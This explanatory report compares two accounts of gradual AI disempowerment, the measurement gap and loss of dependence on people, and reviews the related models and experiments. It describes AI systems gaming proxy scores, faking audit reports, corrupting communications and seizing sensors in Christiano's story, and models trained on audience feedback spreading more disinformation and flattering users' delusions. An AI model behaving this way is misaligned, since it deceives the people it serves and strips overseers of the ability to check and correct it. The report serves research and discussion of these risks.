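# Measurement gaps and the loss of dependence on people: two mechanisms of gradual AI disempowerment

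## Two accounts of how people could slowly lose control

Gradual disempowerment describes scenarios in which people gradually lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures as AI takes over more of the work, without a machine rebellion or a sudden seizure of power. Disempowerment here means losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It is relative if people stay well off but decide less and less, and absolute if they can no longer meet their basic needs.

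Much of the discussion of gradual disempowerment draws on two texts, a 2019 forum post by Paul Christiano and a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors. They describe different causes, though readers often treat them as versions of the same story. In Christiano's post, powerful optimizers pursue what people can measure, which diverges from what people want. In the paper, economies, states and cultures stop needing human labor and thought, and so lose much of their reason to serve people. This report calls these two mechanisms the measurement gap and the loss of dependence.

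### Some basic terms

An AI system is software that takes in information and produces text, predictions, decisions or actions. Developers mostly train today's systems on large amounts of data instead of writing rules by hand. An optimizer is anything that searches through options and keeps the ones that score best. The training process is an optimizer, and the finished system can be one too. So can a company that tries a thousand advertisements and keeps running whichever sells the most.

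An optimizer needs a score, but most of what people care about has no ready-made numerical measure. So people supply a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, such as reported crime for crime or profit for value to customers. The measurement gap is the difference between what the proxy rewards and what people want, and it grows as an optimizer optimizes the proxy harder.

The principal is the person or organization an AI system acts for, such as a shopper with a digital assistant or a ministry that automates its benefits office. Intent alignment means that the system tries to do what its principal wants. An intent-aligned system can still be bad at this, and its principal may want something terrible for everybody else.

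### "You get what you measure"

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published *What failure looks like* on the discussion site LessWrong on 17 March 2019. He said that AI catastrophe would probably not match the stereotype, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity. He offered a story in two parts instead. Part I, "You get what you measure", describes a slow catastrophe, which he called "going out with a whimper".

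Part I of Christiano's account starts from a contrast between two tasks. Trial and error can find ways to get Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to check. No quick test shows whether someone has helped Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her. Christiano claims that machine learning makes the measurable kind of task far easier, and so widens a gap between the two kinds that already exists in companies and governments. In his scenario, police forces create a false sense of security and hide their failures. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, while advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is having an effect on the world. For a while, people correct the measures that stand in for their real goals, but the corrections eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and in the end human intentions no longer determine where society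 goes.

In Part II, by contrast, training produces systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only as long as that serves their interests, which can end in a sudden breakdown ("going out with a bang"). Accounts of *slow* loss of control draw on Part I, as does the comparison with the 2025 paper. However, Christiano expected the two problems to interact, and he saw no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy.

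Christiano presented both parts of the post as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", a condition that retellings tend to drop. His median expectation at the time was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. He wrote that in Part I "our only problem is specifying goals". When the commenter Wei Dai listed other ways for an AI future to go badly, such as groups of people each using AI to build their own flawed utopia, Christiano replied that several of these were unrelated to intent alignment as such.

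### "Gradual disempowerment"

Nearly six years later, on 28 January 2025, Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released the paper *Gradual Disempowerment: Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*. In July 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published a version titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. It is a position paper, meaning that it defends a view.

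Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do, a question Christiano's post hardly touches. Part of their answer is explicit control, meaning deliberate steering through voting, consumer choice and the like. The other part is what they call implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people to function. AI that replaces human labor and cognition weakens both. The damage in one domain can then spread to others, since economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. They see this process ending in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they class with extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive.

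*Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes more concretely how people would come to allow this. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems that outcompete human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. These early adopters do well, so their competitors follow. Some years later, a corporate board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better business strategy. Nobody has to be deceived for this to happen, and the AI systems follow human directions.

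Because of that last feature, the paper's problem comes later than the one in Christiano's post in the usual ordering of AI problems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, called gradual disempowerment a "Phase 2" problem. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and they lose if they fail. If they succeed, they then face gradual disempowerment. Christiano's Part I describes a Phase 1 failure.

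Both texts are arguments about where incentives lead, and neither rests on an experiment. How plausible each mechanism sounds is separate from how much evidence supports it.

### Why readers merge the two accounts

In both accounts, life looks good for quite some time. Christiano wrote that "people really will be getting richer for a while", but he added that appearing prosperous is itself one of the easily measured goals that the optimizers in his account pursue, so visible prosperity is weak evidence that things are going well. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that the loss of influence could go along with apparent prosperity, because an economy run by more capable workers produces more.

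Neither account needs an AI coup, though one may well follow the events in Part I of Christiano's. In the comments under his post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the wording led readers to think no robot army ever takes control, and he cited a Vox article that had read it that way. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps after about a year. But he did not think robot armies were a near-term concern within Part I itself, where he imagined people building systems that really do avoid killing anyone. He emphasized the earlier period because people could still have changed the outcome then, and by the time of any robot army it would be far too late.

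In both accounts, there is also no clear moment of failure. Christiano expected that there might be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Ordinary people would have a vague sense that something was wrong, and intellectual elites would honestly disagree about whether the situation was even bad. In the 2025 paper, there is no clear moment because each replacement of a person by a machine is a small and locally sensible step.

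In both accounts, the process called "gradual" could still be quick. Mowshowitz points out that it is gradual only compared with the standard takeover scenario, and that it might not take very many years. Christiano said similarly that an onlooker might experience Part I as quite brief. He remarked that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy output) in 2050, it is not clear that anyone really cares what happened in 2048 and 2049.

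These common features concern how the loss would look to somebody living through it. That person could not tell which of the two mechanisms was at work just from knowing that people were getting richer, that no machine had rebelled and that nobody could name the day it went wrong.

Readers merge the two accounts partly through carelessness and partly because the texts overlap in content. In Part I of Christiano's account, human reasoning becomes "weaker and weaker" next to reasoning honed by trial and error, and human control over the levers of power becomes less and less effective. Out of context, that could be read as a description of the loss of dependence on people. Kulveit and colleagues, in turn, say that AI systems may amplify existing misalignments with human preferences by optimizing societal systems more powerfully. This is close to Christiano's mechanism, although their paper mainly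 argues for a different one.

Later writers have mostly let the two accounts overlap. 80,000 Hours summarizes the 2025 paper's argument as six claims, several of them about reliance on human labor and thinking. But it uses the measurement gap to explain why AI-run systems drift away from human interests, saying that they advance "proxies of success" that don't quite match what is good for people. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, treats the paper as further grounding for Christiano's 2019 prediction. Tom Davidson is more careful in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He compares Christiano's whimper to only one version of the threat, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power, and are perhaps somewhat better aligned than Christiano assumed.

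In 2019, Wei Dai raised a related worry that a vivid story about one AI risk would stick in readers' minds until they took it for the main or only risk. Something like this may have happened with Part I. It was for years a well-known story of slow failure, so a new paper about slow failure was bound to look like a longer version of it.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt read it differently. Commenting on the paper in January 2025, within days of its release, he said that the difference between its story and "You get what you measure" is important. One way to see why is to imagine solving the measurement problem completely, so that every proxy matched its goal and every AI system pursued exactly what its principal wanted. That would prevent the failure described in Part I, but it would not make a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes depend on them again.

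### Misalignment, structural risk, misuse, and a word with two uses

Whether either mechanism is an "AI alignment problem" depends on how one sorts AI risks. The usual categories are misalignment, misuse and structural risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misalignment as harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses AI to bring about. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, and that correcting one actor or system would not prevent. This category owes much to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which argued for a structural perspective about a month before Christiano's post appeared. Shah and colleagues warn that a single scenario can fall into several categories at once.

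The word "alignment" can also cause confusion. In most technical writing, it describes a property of AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues also apply it to economies, states and cultures, which count as aligned to the extent that they produce what people want. AI systems can be aligned even when the larger system they belong to is not. If each trading system in the example above does precisely what its bank wants, each one is intent-aligned. The financial system they make up may still serve the public worse than the old one did, and Kulveit and colleagues would call that misalignment.

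When Mowshowitz writes about solving alignment in Phase 1, he means aligning AI systems. In the 2025 paper, the things already misaligned with human preferences are institutions, some of them much older than computers. It is therefore consistent to claim that humanity could solve alignment in the first sense and still end up with an economy that is misaligned in the second. Whether that claim is true is a harder question, and people who disagree about it are sometimes just using the word "alignment" differently.

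## How pursuing what can be measured turns against what people want

Anyone who has worked to a target has encountered the measurement gap on a small scale. Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that machine learning can turn this ordinary nuisance into a loss of control. In his account, people eventually rely on optimizers even to fix a failing score, and those optimizers pursue scores of their own. Any of the steps leading to that point might not happen, and critics have disputed several.

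### Why trial and error favors what people can measure

In Christiano's example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can send out a hundred different messages and see which ones work. It can also build a model that predicts his behavior and search for the message most likely to move him. Helping Bob decide for himself is harder, because the answer depends on whether Alice's election would help create the kind of society he wants, which nobody will know until long after the campaign. Data can still help, but interpreting it requires understanding why a piece of advice leads to a good outcome.

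Christiano lists several more pairs of this kind. It is fairly easy to measure whether people feel less uncertain, but much harder to measure whether they know more about the world. It is also easier to measure reported life satisfaction than how good people's lives are, reported crime than actual crime, and wealth on paper than effective control over resources. People use the easier measures because, in ordinary conditions, they are decent guides to the harder ones. For example, reported crime usually falls when actual crime falls.

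But other things lower reported crime too. Donald Hobson, a commenter under Christiano's post, imagined an AI system that is given the job of reducing crime rates and makes the crime report forms longer. A police chief might think of that and a handful of other tricks, but would probably reject most of them as shameful or too risky. A search over millions of strategies covers far more tricks and rejects only those that score badly. Christiano expects something similar in legislation, where pressure to *seem* to solve constituents' problems would eventually produce convincing narratives and weaken people's ability to notice problems.

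Poor measures can also gain influence without everyone adopting them. In a discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, a 2021 post by the researcher Richard Ngo, Christiano argued that firms, governments and people pursue a mix of objectives, only some of which are easy to measure. He said that those with easily measured objectives are more successful and so come to control a growing share of resources.

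### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how a score can diverge from the goal it is meant to measure. Suppose a police force has 10 units of effort. It spends *a* units on burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, and *b* units on fraud and domestic abuse, which they often do not. The value to the public is √a + √b, so the first unit spent on either kind of crime does more good than the tenth. The city council sees only reported crime figures, so it rewards the force for √a.

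An even split gives the public √5 + √5, or 4.47, and no other split gives more. If the force puts all its effort into *a*, the public gets √10, or 3.16. This raises the score by 41%, from 2.24 to 3.16, but lowers the value to the public by 29%.

Most of the damage comes from the last units shifted. When one unit is shifted away from the even split, the score rises by almost 10% and the public loses about half a percent. When the last unit is shifted, the score rises by about 5% and the public loses 21% of what it still had. A council that tried a mild version of the incentive would see a clear gain and hardly any harm, and might well conclude that a stronger version would be even better.

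Suppose the force can also spend *f* units on turning victims away at the front desk, and this improves the figures just as much as real policing does. The score becomes √a + √f, which is highest when the force spends 5 units on *a*, 5 on *f* and nothing on *b*. The score is then twice what it was under the even split, and the public gets half of what it had. If turning victims away improves the figures twice as much as policing does, so that the score is √a + 2√f, the force will spend 8 of its 10 units on turning them away.

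| What the force does | *a* | *b* | *f* | Score | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits its effort evenly | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Leans toward the score | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Works only for the score | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Also fakes the score | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| Fakes it twice as well | 2 | 0 | 8 | 7.07 | 1.41 |

In this example, once the force works only for the score, the score multiplied by the value to the public is always 10, however good the force gets at faking. So if better faking doubles the score, it also halves the value.

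The example leaves out growth, which greatly affects how bad the outcome is. AI would presumably add to the 10 units as well as redirect them. With 20 units, all of them on *a* and none on faking, the public gets √20, or 4.47, the same as at the start. With more than 20, people are better off than they were at the start, though still 29% short of what the same effort could have given them. If faking works twice as well as policing, it takes 100 units to break even. Christiano's prediction that people really will get richer for a while fits a world in which growth is ahead of faking, but the arithmetic doesn't show how long that would last.

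### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Economists met this problem when they tried to explain why many employment contracts specify a fixed wage, even though their theory recommended performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by pointing out that most jobs have several parts. Performance pay makes people work harder, but it also directs their attention toward whichever part earns the money. The paper's main example is a plan to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Some teachers might cheat instead. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

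In the formal version, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure, perhaps with some error, and one the employer cannot measure at all. How burdensome the work is for the worker depends only on the total effort, so the two tasks compete directly. The worker will do a certain amount of work without any bonus. If the worker completely neglects the unmeasured task, the whole job is worth nothing to the employer.

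Under these assumptions the best bonus for the measured task is zero, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Any positive bonus makes an hour on the measured task pay better than an hour on the other one, so the worker spends every hour on it and the job becomes worthless. Without a bonus, the worker doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the employer's instructions. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why contracts for home remodeling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can be miserable for the homeowner. A contractor offered one would save time by cutting back on courtesy and attention to detail. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify quality and check it.

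The result depends on the tasks competing for effort. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding the basic skills would be a better idea than it seems when they are considered alone. The fixed wage also works only because most people will do a decent job for a salary, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an AI system. If developers produced a system by keeping whatever scored best, they can't just weaken the incentive and count on the system to do a decent job anyway.

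### When an incomplete score has to end badly

Holmstrom and Milgrom asked how strongly an employer should tie rewards to a measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if an optimizer keeps increasing a measure indefinitely.

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. A robot is given a score that covers only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. Physical limits make it impossible to keep increasing every attribute, and each attribute has a minimum. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score toward the highest level the limits allow. They assume nothing else about how the robot works.

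If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its floor, because if one were still above its floor, the robot could trade a little of it for more of something the score includes. A floor may be quite tolerable. In the example above, the police force stops working on fraud altogether, and the public loses 29%.

The main theorem gives the conditions for a worse outcome. It concerns the set of all physically possible states of the world with at least a given level of utility. If this set is *compact* for every level, which here means that it doesn't extend to infinity in any direction, then optimizing any incomplete score will eventually push utility down to any chosen level, however low, as long as some neglected attribute has a low enough minimum. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some level, there is an incomplete score that a robot could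 maximize while utility keeps returning to that level.

Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough for this, meaning that the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows. The result also assumes that total utility and total resource use are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and that the resources needed to increase an attribute never fall to almost nothing. Diminishing returns, at least, seem realistic for most of what people want. The requirement of a very low floor is more restrictive, because something outside the score must be able to get extremely bad. Public trust or political freedom might qualify.

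Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the score. The sum of the squares of the four attributes cannot exceed 100. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly, and this happens whichever two attributes are in the score. The police example is a smaller version of this. If x and y stand for the results √a and √b, the limit of 10 units of effort becomes x² + y² = 10.

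A score can also fail without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines scores that give some credit to an instrumental goal, something worth having only because it leads to something else. In the paper's main example, an agent can stay at the instrumental goal or move on to the terminal goal, which people want for its own sake. The terminal goal carries a very large reward, but going there commits the agent to a long time in a state with little reward. If the score gives even a small reward for staying at the instrumental goal, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying there forever. Similarly, a charity could grow its endowment forever and never make a grant. Profit, the proxy in Christiano's example of corporations, can lead to the same mistake because money is mostly useful for what it buys.

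### Repairing the score

People usually revise a score after setting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that outcomes can be better when the person replaces the score at regular intervals. Each new score has to cover the attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they require. The robot may trade neglected attributes for measured ones, but it must not waste them. If it also changes the world slowly enough between updates, every step is an improvement until the attributes competing for a place in the score matter equally. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this speed limit as a requirement that the robot not change the world faster than people can react. They also require that it not interfere with people's ability to change the score.

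Christiano expects both of these conditions to break down eventually, and he described how in a 2021 short story. In the story, machine learning runs factories, investment funds and much of national defense. People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so they judge by results. At first there are some embarrassing failures. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, the drones defending a city let the enemy take it, because they can corrupt the communications that would have reported the loss.

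None of these problems is hard to fix. People impose a large penalty whenever a fraud comes to light later, and the systems learn to avoid anything that will look suspicious next year. People use satellite data to check what comes through the communication links. Auditors are themselves audited, and if someone tampered with one camera, a hundred others would show it. For a long time this works, and by every measure people are healthier and happier.

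Meanwhile, more and more of the checking is automated. Machines build the sensors and maintain the surveillance, and nobody really understands the regulations. People train skeptical AI auditors, but these always find a problem they can't demonstrate in terms a person would understand, while less skeptical auditors never find anything. In the end, the AI systems seize the sensors, replace the data with readings that always look good, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

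Adding more sensors doesn't save the people in the story, because each new layer of checking still has to optimize something they can already measure. Real improvements come from people who think of a new way to check or can tell a real warning from a bogus one, and that happens at human speed. Stopping is also hard, because a country that shut down its machines while others kept theirs running would give up any hope of defending itself.

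One reader asked why no inspector AI would collect a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the sensors. Christiano answered that the plan would have to not look clearly bad to people even after somebody had pointed out all the catches. It might depend on dynamics that people cannot follow, or that would be far too expensive to test. This is a lot to assume, and he didn't present the story as his central forecast. He said that in the story alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society is more competent and the outcome is worse, and he guessed that it was around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He expected something better mainly because people would have longer to work on the problem and would get much further with it.

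*What failure looks like* is vague about why people couldn't turn back before it was too late. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, suggests five reasons. Anyone who gives up the AI systems before others do falls behind. Influential people profit from the systems and lobby against restrictions. It is unclear whether things are going badly, since all the easily measured numbers are rising. After a while, society can't function without the systems and has stopped teaching people the skills to replace them. Finally, the systems may oppose any repair that would lower their scores. Christiano gave the most weight to something like this last reason in a later clarification, which a commenter quotes under the post. He wrote that he thinks misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem becomes permanent.

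Clarke also gives a real example of reported crime differing from actual crime. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures influence officers' promotions and pay. Clarke, relying on a podcast, says that one year the reported crime rate in New York City was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that it was really down only about 40%. If these figures are right, about half of the reported improvement was fake. Clarke thinks people found this out because outsiders can usually understand human institutions to some extent, and he worries that machine learning systems will be harder to understand.

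Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He thought such systems were much easier to interpret than human beings, so replacing individual people with them shouldn't make tampering harder to catch. A single system that replaced a whole institution would probably be more opaque than the institution, but he expected replacements of individual people to be the relevant case while the failure could still be prevented. Clarke accepted the correction but doubted that institutions made up of AI systems would keep the structure that makes human ones understandable.

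### Objections to the mechanism

The history of optimization gives some reason for calm. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a December 2019 post, describes how the mathematician George Dantzig tried to plan his own diet with his simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best solution to certain problems with many constraints. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods and got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

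Hobson similarly argued that a system learning by trial and error has to make its errors in public. If it lengthened the crime report forms, people would quickly notice and forbid the change. This would happen many times before the system found a trick that nobody noticed, and by then people would have learned a good deal about how such systems fail. He expected the result to be no worse aligned than modern capitalism.

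I find this convincing for the early stages, but each round of repairs removes only the tricks that people can see. Dantzig was safe because anyone can tell that a diet with 500 gallons of vinegar is unworkable. In the failures that worry Christiano, the evidence still looks fine. As he told Carl Shulman in the 2019 comments, recognizing the problem at that point would mean engaging with facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension.

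The researcher Tobias Baumann raised a more basic objection, questioning why powerful AI would make this problem worse when people, especially in organizations, already optimize for what is easy to measure. Today's machine learning may be unable to pursue goals that are hard to measure, but Baumann saw this as a limitation of current methods and thought a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue them. He regarded the problems in the post as long-standing ones that might get better or worse with advanced AI.

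Christiano replied that "machine learning" mostly refers to a few technologies that either "try a bunch of things and do more of what works" or predict what will work and then do it. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. He agreed that being especially good at easily measured goals is not a general or necessary feature of AI, but added that, in a real sense, getting past this requires "solving alignment".

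This concession limits Part I to a forecast about one family of training methods, and the forecast would lose much of its force if developers learned to train systems toward goals that nobody can score. But the reply doesn't concede that greater intelligence would be enough. A very intelligent system might know what Bob would conclude after careful thought and still talk him into voting for Alice, because that is what its training rewarded. The reply also doesn't answer Baumann's question about how much worse AI would make an old problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the same comments, thought that the problem was already quite bad before machine learning and that existing systems were making it much worse. This disagreement is about the size of the effect, and experiments are a better way to settle it than further argument.

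Kulveit, commenting on the post in 2019, gave a different reason for careful optimism. Human values might be a complex combination of easily measured goals and complex models of the world, in which case a sufficiently rich set of proxies could represent what people care about. In the police example, adding √b to the score would close the gap. Kulveit said that he didn't know whether this was true, and that the proxies might stop representing human values as the systems grew and evolved further. This approach would also rely heavily on the models of the world, because knowing whether the police *prevented* a crime requires knowing what would have happened without them, which can't be read off any list of measurements.

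Shah objected that Part I seems to assume human reasoning will stay about as powerful as it is now. As AI systems improve, people could use them to reason better, and he somewhat expected this to solve the problem by default. In the 2021 discussion of Ngo's post, Christiano agreed that AI would improve humanity's ability to steer the future in many ways. But human reasoning is currently almost the only thing steering it, and he expected human reasoning to lose ground relative to other kinds of reasoning once they could steer too, even if people benefited enormously.

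The two agree that AI will help people think, but it is an open question whether it will help enough for people to keep up. Christiano includes helping somebody figure out what is true in his list of things that are hard to measure. A system that people train to improve their reasoning might instead make them more confident in their reasoning, and to them the two would feel much the same. Shah could still be right, because people can sometimes check an argument that they could never have come up with themselves. The more often they can do this, the more plausible his prediction is.

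Shulman doubted that the situation in Part I could last. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse things like Facebook's maximization of clicks. If they have already lost the power to do that, he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future. Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied that somewhat aligned systems may aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. SoerenMind added that using AI to solve alignment would work best if people could check its solutions, but in that case supervising the AI would already have been relatively easy.

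## Experiments and observations on the measurement gap

Language models are convenient for testing the measurement gap because their developers routinely work with a proxy. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for human judgment, much as the number of reported crimes is a proxy for the number committed.

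### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can push such a score before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human opinions would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of people and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller proxy models on data labeled by the gold model, optimized a language model against each proxy, and kept checking the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

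The curve depends on the distance *d* between the original language model and the optimized one. (Technically, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favorite. The gold score *R*, which starts at zero, then follows

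R = d(α − βd)

where α reflects how much optimization helps at first and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. If α is 2 and β is 0.5, the gold score climbs to 2 at d = 2 and is back at zero at d = 4. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself step by step toward high-scoring answers, gives

R = d(α − β log d)

with its own values of α and β. After the peak this curve falls more slowly, and it gets back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance instead of twice. Gao and colleagues found the first formula using values of *n* up to 1,000. It then accurately predicted an experiment that went up to 60,000.

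Ordinary random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. With that kind of error, the gold score would lag behind the proxy score but keep rising. So either the error was of a less ordinary kind, or the optimization was doing something other than picking answers that the proxy overrated by chance. The police force that turns victims away at the front desk is an example of the second possibility.

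Larger proxy models and more comparisons made the problem milder, and a larger language model did not make it worse. With 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the difference between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence against the fear that a more capable system always exploits its proxy more, since the experiment compared only two sizes.

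The experiment involved no people, and the proxy never changed during a run. A company whose chatbot got worse could collect new comparisons and train a new reward model, the kind of repair Christiano expects to work for a long time.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length, which a model can easily exploit, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

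In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that the best gain achievable from M comparisons grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where K is the earlier distance measure without the square root. Once K passes about log M, further optimization adds nothing and risks doing harm. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

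Because of the logarithm, collecting more feedback would close the gap only slowly. Doubling the gain that the data can support means quadrupling the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer who started with 1,000 relevant comparisons would need about a trillion. But the proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about which answers are good, so asking people about the latest model's own answers might work better.

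### Winning over customers, voters and followers

A business is more likely to care about sales than about a reward model's score. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose between two messages. The training reinforced whichever message the majority chose. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

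Each trained model then competed with its untrained version, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o compared the messages with the facts the models were given and flagged misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
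| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The effect was largest in Qwen's social media posts. Their win rate rose by 7.5 points and disinformation nearly tripled, despite instructions to be truthful. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that there had been 80. In the elections task, both models won more votes and made more things up, and their populist rhetoric increased by roughly a tenth.

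The other results are less clear. Qwen misrepresented products about 40% more often after training but did hardly any better with customers, so the misrepresentation can't have helped much. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. For the method with the 6.3% gain, deception rose by 5.7%, which is within the variation between repeated checks.

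El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographics, and the trained models still won. Misrepresentation in sales and populism rose again, by 18% and 19% on average, but average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. How much the training reduces honesty therefore depends a good deal on what the audience rewards.

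Real people, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama's pitch. They chose it in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, which is very close to the simulated result. But they were judging how attractive a pitch was and never received the product. Real customers can look things up, leave bad reviews and return what they bought. El and Zou acknowledge that, for this reason, training on feedback from real users might lead to less fabrication.

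### What users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were researchers at Anthropic, and their co-authors Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team had Claude models classify the conversations to protect privacy. On a test set, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

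Sharma and colleagues define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This is narrower than losing influence, since a well-informed citizen whom the government ignores could count as fully empowered. The definition suits the measurement gap better than the loss of dependence. They connect Christiano's scenario to distorted beliefs and value judgments, and they say that the process in Kulveit and colleagues' paper could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

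A transcript rarely shows what somebody did afterwards, so the study mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. The most common severe problem was reality distortion, such as the assistant confirming a delusion about a government plot, which occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases of people handing over their moral judgments or personal decisions were rarer, but each kind occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development.

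Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some sent a message the assistant had drafted and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably too low, since few people return to tell a chatbot that its advice was bad.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true of all three kinds. Interactions in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief were also rated better than average, but ratings were much lower when users had acted against their values. People can notice that they regret sending a message, but they don't notice that a belief is false while they still hold it.

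Because developers use human feedback in training, these ratings are close to a direct observation of the measurement gap. Training on thumbs up alone would somewhat favor replies that flatter people's delusions. However, the ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how those users would have rated a more careful reply.

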